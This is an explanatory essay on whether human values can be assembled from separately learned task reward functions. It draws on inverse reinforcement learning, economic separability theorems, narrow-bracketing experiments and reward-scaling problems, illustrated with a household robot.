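# Whether broad human values decompose into a library of task-level reward functions

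## What does it mean to assemble values from task rewards?

Value learning is artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what people want, usually from what they do, so that a machine can act on it. Most of the practical work deals with one task at a time. Researchers record people driving, cooking or crossing a room, and fit a numerical rule, called a reward function, that explains the recorded behaviour. A person's overall values are much broader, and nobody has a recording of them. One conceivable way to capture them is to build a library, which is a collection of many task rewards plus a rule that combines them into a single choice. It is hard to say whether a library could ever account for someone's values, partly because people who discuss the question tend to have different claims in mind.

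### Rewards, policies and utilities

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. In chess the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory tutorial, defines the total, or return, as $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state.

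The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Reward and Q-value can rank actions differently. Suppose a robot cook can either wipe the counter or stir the pan. Wiping earns 1 point now but lets the pan burn at the next step, for −10. Stirring earns nothing now and 5 points at the next step, when the dish is done. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and no later rewards, wiping has a Q-value of $1 - 9 = -8$ and stirring has a Q-value of $4.5$.

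A utility function, by contrast, is a single ranking of whole outcomes, expressed in numbers. The ranking comes from preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats as comparisons between options. A utility function need not value each extra unit of a good thing equally. As the LessWrong entry *utility function* explains, consistency applies to how someone values complete final outcomes, so an elderly woman may consistently value her first hour of company in an afternoon far more than her third. The return, which adds up scores step by step, is one special kind of utility.

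Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, a woman crosses a room every morning. The straight route is 4 metres long, including one wet metre, and the way round is 7 metres and dry. She goes round. Assume that her reward is −1 for each metre walked and a further $-w$ for each wet metre. The straight route then scores $-4-w$ and the way round $-7$, so if she picks the better route, $w$ is at least 3. Another morning, a chair lengthens the dry route to 11 metres and she takes the straight route, so $w$ is at most 7. Under these assumptions, she would walk somewhere between 3 and 7 extra metres to avoid a wet one. This is an exchange rate, meaning how much of one thing she would give up for one unit more of another.

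The inference assumed that she chooses well and that only distance and water matter to her. Even if both assumptions are true, more than one reward function fits her routes. If every number in her reward were doubled, she would walk the same routes. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since every route is then equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and found that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal.

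Inverse reinforcement learning nevertheless works at scale. Rawat and Rust's survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes its use on Google Maps data. From 110 million trips, a model with 360 million parameters recovered how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. This is the largest published application they know of, and it covers only the task of choosing a route.

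### A household assistant

Suppose a robot cleans, cooks, and looks after an elderly resident in one home. Its makers inferred a separate reward for each job, using only examples of people doing that job.

Rewards of roughly this kind already exist. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) gives one for preparing breakfast. The robot earns a high reward when every condition of the goal holds, and smaller rewards for useful intermediate steps such as putting things by the toaster. It also earns reward for picking up a fragile item that a person might drop, and loses reward for the time and distance each action takes. In a kitchen experiment in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot arm carries a knife. The true reward is for keeping the knife away from the stove and the cat and not pointing the blade at the cat. The distances to a mug, a piece of lego and a Rubik's cube are distractors that the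 learning method has to ignore.

Teaching a robot one household job at a time is also common practice. *Pixel* (2026) collected 133 demonstrations of vacuuming, 108 of fetching a snack from a drawer and handing it over, and 89 of hanging up a person's jacket. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a study design that is even closer to the example. Over three visits to a real house, people who care for older adults, from nurses to neighbours, guide a pair of robot arms through household tasks. They have no background in robotics, and on the last visit they invent tasks of their own. Each participant builds a library of skills and strings them together into recipes.

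Both of these projects, though, build libraries of skills rather than rewards, because they learn movements directly from the demonstrations. The case for learning a reward is that it separates the aim from the way of reaching it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) splits the problem of getting a machine to do what its user intends into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. An engineer can then check the aim on its own and later plug in a more capable agent. Rawat and Rust point out that an inferred reward can also guide behaviour in situations outside the demonstrations. If the assistant moves to a house with a different kitchen, its old arm movements may be useless, but the reward for "dinner ready, nothing burnt" still applies.

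Assembling values from task rewards becomes difficult when two tasks compete for the same time. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests household robots on 8,707 scenes in which the available actions serve different values. In one, there is water across a hallway and a woman is crouched against the wall, crying. The robot can mop up before somebody slips, or comfort her. A cleaning reward scores the mopping and a care reward scores the comforting, but neither assigns a value to the other action.

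### How much the library would have to capture

"What people value" can be read broadly or narrowly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the two ends of this spectrum in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital. At the ambitious end, an AI system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. Over months and years, it might adopt subgoals quite different from the person's own if those seemed to serve the person's real goals better. At the narrow end, the system learns the subgoals and instrumental values (things people want as means to something else) that the person is pursuing now, such as making an appointment on Tuesday that inconveniences nobody or fixing a software bug without introducing new ones. It may correct mistakes that the person would recognise as mistakes,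 but it does not look for better goals.

The assistant's three rewards are all at the narrow end. Christiano thought the ambitious end very hard to reach, because it requires answers to questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and judgements about population ethics and technologies nobody has seen. In many such cases he doubted that there is a unified notion of "what I want". But he also took seriously the worry that anything less ambitious would be inadequate, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans.

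He gave three reasons to think that narrow learning can achieve more than it first appears to. First, some instrumental goals are very broad, such as staying in effective control of one's AI systems, acquiring resources, or better understanding what one wants. A system that had learned these goals robustly could pursue them ingeniously and keep asking its user questions as circumstances changed. Second, a system that didn't understand someone's long-term preferences might still catch errors in their thinking, since such errors usually defeat the person's short-term aims too. One could then define a person's values as whatever they would endorse after long deliberation improved in this way. Third, people with good assistants may be able to form and carry out sophisticated plans themselves, so help with short-term goals could be all they need.

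In each of these arguments, the person assembles their own values by steering, deliberating or planning, and the machine helps. None of the arguments depends on narrow rewards adding up to those values. One can therefore accept all of Christiano's arguments for narrow learning and still think that a library of task rewards would poorly describe what anyone values.

In a companion essay, *Act based agents*, Christiano added that a system guided by short-term preferences can tolerate errors in its model of them. Even a crude model of people implies that they would not approve of being killed, and a roughly correct one will lead the system to ask its user and avoid manipulating them. However, the system has only as much foresight as the user. He acknowledged that "narrow" needed a clearer definition. A chess player can have preferences about a move, about keeping a bishop, about winning, about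 the respect that winning brings, and about a fulfilling life, and Christiano could not say at which point in this sequence learning stops being feasible or safe. A further difficulty is that instrumental values lapse when circumstances change. People stop wanting a currency that no longer buys anything, and a system that learned only that they wanted it cannot tell why they stopped.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, uses the same two terms but distinguishes them differently. In *What is ambitious value learning?* he defines ambitious value learning as learning, from human behaviour, an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a machine maximising it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. He treats this purely as a way of defining good behaviour, and allows unlimited computing power and data. He sees no material difference between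 a utility function and a reward function, provided that either can depend on the whole history. He defines narrow value learning as any method, including plain imitation, that produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain, with no expectation that it will handle novel situations.

Christiano separates narrow from ambitious value learning by whether the system learns means or ultimate ends, while Shah separates them by whether the range of situations is limited or unlimited. If Shah is right, narrow learning gradually becomes ambitious learning as the domain widens, so adding tasks to a library at least moves it in the right direction. Under Christiano's distinction, however, a library of a thousand household rewards might still contain only means and none of the ends they serve.

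Either way, an ambitious library needs a target to match, and people usually doubt that one exists because human choices contradict each other. In the discussion under his essay, Shah answered that one could in principle rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal. Another participant objected that "best" already assumes a standard for judging which of our choices are mistakes, and that we may never be able to describe that standard. Shah's answer provides a utility function in principle, but no reason to expect it to decompose into tasks such as cooking and cleaning.

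### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Let $r_i$ be the reward for task $i$ at a single step, $R_i$ the total reward for task $i$ over a whole outcome, and $U$ the person's utility. "Values decompose into task rewards" can mean any of four things.

(a) *Separate tasks.* Each task has its own reward, and no two tasks ever compete. If the assistant cooks at six and cleans at eight, a timetable is enough to combine the two rewards. A roboticist who trains one task at a time makes this assumption, even if they don't believe it, because the demonstrations never show two tasks competing.

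(b) *Fixed weights.* Values are a weighted sum, $U = w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + \dots + w_nR_n$, with constant weights. If cooking has weight 2 and cleaning weight 1, the assistant should always require more than two points of cleaning reward to give up one point of cooking reward. Weighted sums are already used within single tasks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that an expert's reward is a linear combination of known features, and gives driving as an example of a task where the right trade-offs are hard to write down. Weighting the features of driving is a much smaller step than weighting driving against everything else in a person's life.

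(c) *A rule that depends on the situation.* Here $U = f(R_1, \dots, R_n; s)$, where $s$ is the situation and $f$ is the combination rule. For example, care outranks everything when the resident has fallen, but it may give way to the laundry on a quiet afternoon. Fixed weights are the special case in which $f$ is a weighted sum and ignores $s$. Researchers use rules of this general sort in modular agents, where a chooser arbitrates between parts that each pursue one task reward, and in multi-objective methods, which handle several rewards at once. If $f$ is unrestricted, the claim risks becoming empty, because $f$ can hold nearly all of the person's values by itself while the task rewards contribute almost nothing. The claim is interesting only if $f$ is much simpler than the values it is supposed to recover.

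(d) *A shared part.* Every task reward is a task goal plus one reward common to all tasks, $r_i = g_i + c$. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, assume this structure and learn $c$ from demonstrations of several tasks. Their example is a household robot that takes out rubbish and mops floors. They argue that checking that the floor is clean is fairly easy, but the shared "common-sense" part is complicated because it covers moving about safely, handling delicate things with care, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors.

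The shared-part claim is about what is inside each task reward, and leaves open how to combine them. Someone can hold it along with any of the other three, and evidence that a robot has learned good manners across ten tasks is no evidence that the ten tasks have fixed weights. The combination even needs some care. Put the shared structure into a weighted sum of rewards at a moment when all the tasks are active, and the result is

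$$\sum_i w_i(g_i + c) = \sum_i w_i g_i + \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)c.$$

If three task rewards each include safety and are added with weight 1, safety is counted three times. Adding a fourth such task raises that to four, even though nobody cares more about safety than before. To avoid this, the library has to store any part that the tasks share only once.

### What a library would need

Five conditions matter if task rewards are to help explain someone's values. Most of them are needed when the library has to determine what the assistant does next, but not when the tasks are scheduled separately and never interact.

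- *Comparable scales.* A point of cleaning reward and a point of cooking reward stand for the same amount of value, or the library contains the exchange rate between them.
- *Separable preferences.* The ranking of options within one task does not depend on how the other tasks stand. If the resident prefers soup to a roast, she prefers it whether or not the floor is clean.
- *Transfer to new tasks.* What the library holds from cooking and cleaning still ranks options correctly when the assistant first does the laundry, or first works in another house.
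- *Stable priorities.* The exchange rates between tasks stay put, or they change in a way that the combination rule already describes.
- *Coverage of conflicts.* The evidence behind the library includes occasions when serving one value costs another, such as a wet hallway with someone crying in it.

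## When can choices between tasks be settled by adding up rewards?

If the household assistant adds up its task rewards and picks the action with the highest total, it can choose the wrong action. This can happen even if its makers know the reward for every task exactly and a point of cleaning reward stands for as much value as a point of cooking reward. Economists worked out when it happens, because they wanted to know when they could treat a shopper's utility as a sum of separate utilities for food, clothing and so on.

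### The independence condition

Describe an outcome by a list of features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, such as how clean the floor is, how good dinner was and how much company the resident had. Adding up rewards assumes that her utility has the form

$$u(x) = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots + v_n(x_n),$$

where each $v_i$ depends on one feature only.

One consequence of this form is easy to check by asking her questions. Pick any group of features, call it $M$, and compare two outcomes that differ only within that group. The remaining features add the same number to both totals, so they cannot affect which total is larger. Write $\succeq$ for "at least as good as" and $z$ for the levels of the remaining features. Then

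$$(x_M, z) \succeq (y_M, z) \text{ for some } z \;\Longrightarrow\; (x_M, z') \succeq (y_M, z') \text{ for every } z'.$$

This is the separability condition again, applied to any group of features instead of only to single tasks. When it holds, economists call $M$ separable from the rest. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives an example where it fails. A commuter with 10 gallons of petrol would rather have a car than a bicycle, but with no petrol she would probably rather have the bicycle.

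So a sum implies separability. Gerard Debreu proved the converse in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). If every group of features is separable from the rest, a sum represents the resident's preferences under four conditions: she can rank all outcomes consistently, tiny changes in a feature never make her ranking jump, at least three features matter to her, and every combination of feature levels is possible. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, credit the result to Debreu and W. M. Gorman.

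The sum is also nearly unique. If another sum with terms $v_i'$ represents the same preferences, then $v_i' = a v_i + b_i$, with the same positive $a$ for every feature. Her rankings of whole outcomes therefore determine how much of one feature she would trade for another, so nobody has to choose weights afterwards.

With only two features, separability isn't enough. Bergstrom's example is the utility $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2^2$. More of either good is always better, so each good is separable from the other. The bundles $(1,1)$ and $(3,0)$ both score 3, and $(3,2)$ and $(8,1)$ both score 17. If some sum represented this ranking, the two ties would mean

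$$v_1(1) + v_2(1) = v_1(3) + v_2(0), \qquad v_1(3) + v_2(2) = v_1(8) + v_2(1).$$

Adding the equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides shows that $(1,2)$ must tie with $(8,0)$, but $(1,2)$ scores 7 and $(8,0)$ scores 8. Debreu showed that, for two features, a sum can represent the choices exactly when no such conflict arises. This requirement, called double cancellation, is that if $(x_1,x_2) \succeq (y_1,y_2)$ and $(y_1,z_2) \succeq (z_1,x_2)$, then $(x_1,z_2) \succeq (z_1,y_2)$.

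A rule that multiplies rewards may still rank bundles the same way as a rule that adds them. Bergstrom points out that $1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ contains a product but equals $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)$. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and taking the logarithm doesn't change how the bundles are ranked.

Many household features, such as whether the resident is awake or the oven is on, have only a few levels. Debreu's theorem doesn't apply to these features because they can't change by tiny amounts. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, gives a table of scores for two features with four levels each. Raising either feature always raises the score, and no two ties combine as they do in Bergstrom's example. But if the ranking came from a sum, three ties in the table would imply a fourth between outcomes that score 27 and 30, so no sum can match the ranking.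 To rule out such cases, an engineer would have to test longer and longer chains of comparisons, which Gonzales notes soon becomes impractical.

Another difficulty is that a library's makers learn each reward from a task on its own. In *Separability* (2015), the philosopher Paul Weirich uses a stricter definition, which requires the ranking of a part taken alone to agree with the ranking of the wholes that contain it. In one of his examples, a diner tasting pepper alone may prefer less of it, but she may prefer two dashes to one on a carrot salad or a beet salad. Her preference is the same for both salads, so the usual condition holds, but someone who studied only her reactions to pepper alone would wrongly conclude that she prefers one dash on her salad.

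### Vacuuming while the resident sleeps

The resident likes the assistant to vacuum when she is awake and hates it when she is asleep. Let the cleaning reward $c$ depend on whether the assistant vacuums ($V$) or not ($N$), and the sleep reward $s$ on whether she is awake ($A$) or asleep ($Z$). A sum that fits both preferences would need

$$c(V) + s(A) > c(N) + s(A) \;\Rightarrow\; c(V) > c(N),$$
$$c(V) + s(Z) < c(N) + s(Z) \;\Rightarrow\; c(V) < c(N).$$

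No pair of rewards can do this, however accurately they are measured. Changing the weights doesn't help, since any weight on $c$ multiplies both sides of both comparisons.

A defender of adding could answer that the rewards describe the wrong things, since the resident objects to being woken, not to vacuuming itself. Suppose the cleaning reward gives 3 points for a clean floor and the sleep reward subtracts 8 points for a broken night. Vacuuming then earns 3 points by day and $3 - 8 = -5$ by night, so a plain sum correctly favors vacuuming by day and not at night. Mongin and Pivato mention that when features depend on each other, describing them differently can sometimes make them independent.

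I think this is the best case for additive rewards, and it covers a lot of ordinary household friction.

Adding up rewards can settle whether an assistant should clean while someone is asleep, but only if the rewards are for results, such as a clean room and undisturbed sleep, and the assistant can predict that the noise will wake her. The knowledge that cleaning affects sleep is then part of the assistant's model of the world rather than part of the rewards.

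New descriptions create two difficulties. The first is that some combinations of results cannot occur, such as vacuuming beside the bed and an undisturbed night, whereas Debreu and Gorman assumed that every combination is possible. Mongin and Pivato addressed this by proving an additive result for more restricted sets of outcomes. The second is knowing when to stop redescribing. If the resident cares about a tidy guest room only when a guest is coming, one can replace "tidy room" with "comfortable guest". If she cares about the guest's comfort only when they are on good terms, one needs yet another description. If this continues far enough, the only feature left is "how well things went overall", and her values are no longer broken into parts.

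### Adding terms for interactions

The other reply keeps the original features and adds a term for the troublesome combination:

$$U = c + s + k \cdot [\text{vacuuming and asleep}],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If vacuuming is worth 3 and $k = -8$, the assistant vacuums by day and stops at night.

With yes-or-no features this always works, because a formula with a term for every group of features can reproduce any utility function, but it can require many terms. Ten features give 10 single terms, 45 terms for pairs, 120 for triples, and $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ terms in all. Ten features also describe 1,024 situations. With a constant added, the full formula therefore has as many adjustable numbers as a table that lists the value of every situation separately, so it fits the resident's values without decomposing them.

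Stopping at pairs would leave a manageable 55 numbers, but the formula could not express a rule that involves three features, such as that night-time vacuuming is fine when the resident has taken out her hearing aids. Estimating the number for a pair also requires the right evidence. If everyone who demonstrated vacuuming did it while the resident was awake, $k$ cannot be estimated from the recordings.

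Partial separability makes the problem much smaller. Suppose the ten features fall into two groups of five, one for each task, and the value of the whole is the sum of the two groups' values. Each group then needs at most 31 terms, so the total falls from 1,023 to at most 62. This reduction depends on there being no interaction in the 25 pairs, out of 45, that have one feature from each task, and demonstrations of one task at a time can't test that assumption.

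### Tasks that share a budget

Tasks can compete for time even when their rewards don't interact, because an hour of cooking leaves one hour less for cleaning. Adding up the rewards still identifies the best overall plan, but the shared time limit makes that plan harder to find by handling each task separately.

Economists studied the same problem with money. Strotz (1957), in *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, considered a shopper whose utility has branches:

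$$U = U\big[V^A(q_{a1}, q_{a2}, \dots), \dots, V^M(q_{m1}, q_{m2}, \dots)\big].$$

Each $V$ is the utility from one category, such as food or clothing, and each $q$ is an amount of one good in it. A shopper with this kind of utility can budget in two stages, first dividing her money among the categories and then spending each share without thinking about the others. Strotz took the familiarity of this habit as evidence that people's utility has this structure, but the evidence is weak, since people might budget this way simply because it is easier.

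The second stage needs only separability. In Bergstrom's version, once Sarah knows her clothes budget and the prices of clothes, she can choose clothes without knowing the price of anything else. The first stage requires more, because she has to decide how much to spend on clothes before choosing any. She would like to use one "price of clothing" in place of all the individual prices. In *Homothetic Separability and Consumer Budgeting*, Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1970) constructed a procedure for dividing the money and showed that it is consistent if and only if utility separates into homothetic parts.

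Preferences are homothetic if multiplying two bundles by the same number never changes which one a person prefers. The lecture notes *Homotheticity and Separability* (2023) prove that someone with such preferences buys everything in proportion to her budget. Cleaning would be homothetic if an assistant with twice the time should spend twice as long on every room. But most people would want the first hour to go to the kitchen and bathroom, and the windows cleaned only if there was time to spare. The value of an extra hour of cleaning then depends on how many hours came before it, so a single value per hour can't summarise the category.

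The simplest case has one resource and no rooms to choose between. The assistant has 25 hours a week for cleaning and care. Cleaning for $t$ hours earns $3\sqrt{t}$ points and caring for $t$ hours earns $4\sqrt{t}$, so both have diminishing returns. At the best split, the last moment spent on each task must add the same amount, or moving time from one to the other would raise the total. With $t_1$ hours of cleaning and $t_2$ of care, this means

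$$\frac{3}{2\sqrt{t_1}} = \frac{4}{2\sqrt{t_2}}, \qquad t_1 + t_2 = 25,$$

which gives 9 hours of cleaning and 16 of care. The marginal return is $3/6 = 4/8 = 0.5$ points per hour in both tasks, and the total is 25 points. Spending all 25 hours on care, the task with the higher reward, would earn only 20.

Now suppose a different program plans each task and loses 0.5 points for every hour it books. The cleaning program maximises $3\sqrt{t} - 0.5t$ and books 9 hours. The care program maximises $4\sqrt{t} - 0.5t$ and books 16. Neither needs any information about the other task. Economists call the 0.5 a shadow price, and it measures what one more hour would be worth.

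The price has to be right, though:

| Price per hour | Cleaning books | Care books | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14.1 | 25 | 39.1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 |

A coordinator could find the price by trial and error, raising it when the programs book too many hours and lowering it when hours are left over. The coordinator doesn't need to know either reward function, but must add up the bookings from both tasks, and those bookings are meaningful only if the two rewards use the same units. If the cleaning reward were measured in points half the size, its formula would be $6\sqrt{t}$ and the cleaning program would book 36 hours at a price of 0.5.

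The price also depends on what else is in the library. Adding a third task that earns $5\sqrt{t}$ raises the right price to about 0.71. Cleaning falls to 4.5 hours and care to 8, although the resident values both as much as before. This complicates learning rewards from demonstrations. An observer who sees only that a person stops cleaning after 9 hours can't tell whether that person has a reward of $3\sqrt{t}$ and a price of 0.5, or a reward of $6\sqrt{t}$ and a price of 1.

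Deducting a fixed number of points per hour from each task's reward does not always select the best set of tasks. Suppose 25 hours are available for three jobs, each worth nothing if left unfinished. A deep clean takes 15 hours and is worth 18 points, and two smaller jobs take 12 and 13 hours and are worth 12 and 13 points. The best plan is to do the two smaller jobs, for 25 points. But the deep clean earns 1.2 points per hour and the smaller jobs earn 1, so any deduction low enough to make the smaller jobs worthwhile also makes the deep clean worthwhile. Finding the best plan therefore requires comparing whole combinations of jobs.

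Whether tasks can do without a coordinator is closely related to a question about people that Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) answered in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*. Suppose someone makes one choice involving work and money and another involving food and money. Deciding each in isolation is always harmless only if her utility is separable in work and food and linear in money, so that an extra dollar is worth the same however many she has. For the assistant, time plays the role of money. If it could always hire extra hours at 0.5 points each, an hour would always be worth 0.5 points, and the programs could work without a coordinator. With a fixed 25 hours, each new demand on the assistant's time changes the value of an hour.

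### How people choose one thing at a time

People also decide things separately when they should consider them together, which economists call narrow bracketing. This matters for a library because its makers infer the rewards from choices people make within single tasks.

The classic demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at once, and to read both before answering:

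- A sure gain of \$240 (A), or a 25% chance to gain \$1,000 and otherwise nothing (B).
- A sure loss of \$750 (C), or a 75% chance to lose \$1,000 and otherwise nothing (D).

In the first decision 84% took the sure gain, and in the second 87% took the gamble. Overall, 73% chose A and D, while only 3% chose B and C. Yet A and D together give a 25% chance to win \$240 and a 75% chance to lose \$760. B and C give a 25% chance to win \$250 and a 75% chance to lose \$750, which is \$10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman offered 86 other students the two combinations already added up, all of them chose B and C.

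In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in London with real payoffs of up to £10. Of the 53 participants who saw two separate decisions, 28% chose the inferior pair, compared with none of the 45 who saw the four combinations added up. In a survey of the general US population with large imaginary sums, the share fell from 66% to 6% when the options were combined. Combining the options helped less in another of their examples, where 29% still chose the inferior pair after seeing the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain why.

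They also proved that the problem isn't limited to the original gambles. Suppose a woman would give up \$50 on average to avoid a certain gamble, but only \$20 to avoid the same gamble when every payoff is \$1,000 higher. In each case she can instead take a sure amount, which is \$45 less than the gamble's average payoff in the first case and \$25 less in the second. Deciding separately, she takes the sure amount in the first case and the gamble in the second. If she took the gamble in the first and the sure amount in the second, she would face the same risk and have \$20 more. People who decide separately are sure to avoid such losses only if their dislike of a gamble never changes when a fixed sum is added to all its payoffs.

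These results show error rather than unusual values. B and C pay more than A and D whatever happens, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose A and D. We can't tell from the results exactly how common the error is. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that people make 89% of such decisions narrowly, but their model assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk.

Ellis and Freeman (2020) dropped that assumption in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* and tested each person separately. Their participants divided investments, shared money between other people, and shopped for fictitious goods. In the shopping experiment, the experimenters specified what each bundle was worth, so unusual tastes could not explain a bad choice. Across the three experiments, narrow bracketing best described 73% of people, and broad bracketing, which means taking all the choices into account, best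 described 14%. The classification is approximate, since about half of the participants failed the strict tests of both.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann found the same habit in choices about work, which are closer to the assistant's problem. They paid online workers to decode strings of letters into numbers. One group chose between decoding 15 strings and 30, with the total pay shown for each. Another group had to decode 15 strings anyway and chose whether to do 15 more for extra pay. The final workloads and payments were identical. In one scenario, the first group wanted an average of \$2.88 for the additional work and the second group only \$2.07. A third group, with no compulsory strings, wanted \$2.31 for doing 15, so the compulsory work did not make people ask for more.

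Fallucchi and Kaufmann call this a mistake, because the workers only had to add 15 to 15 and one small payment to another. The evidence for a mistake is a little weaker here than with the gambles, because neither wage is absurd on its own and the experiment shows only that the wording changed the answer. But if the first group's answers are the better guide, a reward function fitted to the second group would underestimate how much the workers dislike tiring work.

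This is a problem even for a library with a perfect combination rule. A machine that watched Tversky and Kahneman's students could learn one reward from the first decision and another from the second. The first reward would be higher for A and the second higher for D, so their sum would be highest for A and D together, the combination that all 86 students rejected when they could see the totals. To avoid this mistake, the machine would need to see people choose between combinations.

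Governments also make many decisions separately, and here it is much harder to tell error from a difference in values. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues calculated the net cost per year of life saved for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States, using published estimates that they adjusted to make them comparable. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over \$10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost was \$19,000 for medical measures, \$48,000 for preventing injuries and \$2.8 million for controlling toxins.

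If only years of life mattered, these figures would be like the different prices that the assistant's two programs used for the same hour. Moving \$2.8 million from the median toxin control to the median medical measure would lose one year of life and gain about 147. In a summary for the think tank NCPA, Tengs reported that 185 measures together cost \$21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, and that the same money spent differently could have saved 1,230,000.

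Scholars disagree about how much actual waste these figures reveal. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, accused John Graham, who worked on the research with Tengs and later ran the federal office that reviews regulations, of encouraging others to misrepresent it. For instance, if some of the toxin controls never took effect, there would be no spending on them to move to medicine.

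The calculation also counts only years of life. Toxin controls may prevent nonfatal illnesses or protect rivers and wildlife, and people may care more about risks they never agreed to take. Unlike the students with their gambles, a government that pays more for some years of life than for others may be acting on values that the ratio leaves out. Those values would have to be very strong to justify paying almost 150 times as much.

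## Can rewards learned in separate tasks be put on one scale?

Splitting the assistant's 25 hours between cleaning and care required both rewards to be in the same units, but rewards inferred from demonstrations have no units. Doubling every number in the reward of the woman avoiding the wet floor didn't change her routes. Similarly, halving the care reward wouldn't change how the assistant cares for the resident, but it would move the best split from 9 hours of cleaning and 16 of care to about 17.3 and 7.7.

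### What one task leaves open

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) points out that even infinitely many demonstrations wouldn't settle which reward is right. The rewards that fit the demonstrations, known as the feasible set, differ in the value they assign to every policy other than the demonstrator's. A library needs the correct values because a compromise between tasks such as cooking and cleaning is usually not the best policy for either, so the assistant has to know how much reward each task loses under the compromise.

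Multiplying by a positive number isn't the only change that leaves the best policy alone. Another is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a long run, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

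Shaping therefore lowers the Q-value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of actions stays the same. For example, ignoring discounting, a shaped cooking reward might add 5 points when the ingredients move from the fridge to the counter and subtract 5 when they leave the counter.

Shaping is also harmless when the assistant adds up Q-values from different tasks, as long as all the tasks use the same discount factor. It does harm when the assistant compares Q-values between tasks. Suppose the assistant always does the job with the highest Q-value, and cooking scores 4 while cleaning scores 3. Shaping the cooking reward with $\Phi(s) = 2$ would lower cooking's score to 2, so the assistant would clean instead, even though the best way to cook is the same under both versions of the reward.

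Researchers often use a rule of thumb to choose a single reward from the feasible set, such as picking the one that most clearly separates the demonstrated behaviour from the alternatives. Such rules often need a limit on the size of the rewards, and Lazzati and colleagues consider only rewards between −1 and 1. This convention is sensible for studying one task, but if the assistant's makers used it for every task, the best possible cushion arrangement could earn as much reward per step as the best possible response to a fall.

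People's errors can be used to put rewards on one scale, but that scale measures how consistently people choose, which is not the same as how much the choice matters. Many methods assume that people choose the better of two options with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in reward. People should then pick the better option 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so a reward function and its double no longer fit the data equally well. Suppose the resident picks an intact mug over a chipped one 98% of the time, which implies a difference of 3.9. She finds two medical treatments harder to tell apart and picks the one that suits her better 73% of the time, which implies a difference of 1. On this scale, the choice of mug matters almost four times as much as the choice of treatment.

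### Means that look like ends

Finding the right multiplier helps only if the reward is for the right things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case, her assistant should cook them more often, but in the second, it should look for healthier ice cream.

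A common way to learn rewards is to show people two short stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. The method assumes that people judge only the reward within each stretch, but they also think about what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if they do so when comparing single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward for a state is its long-run value plus a constant. A state that is useful only as a means to something else therefore gets full credit for what it leads to.

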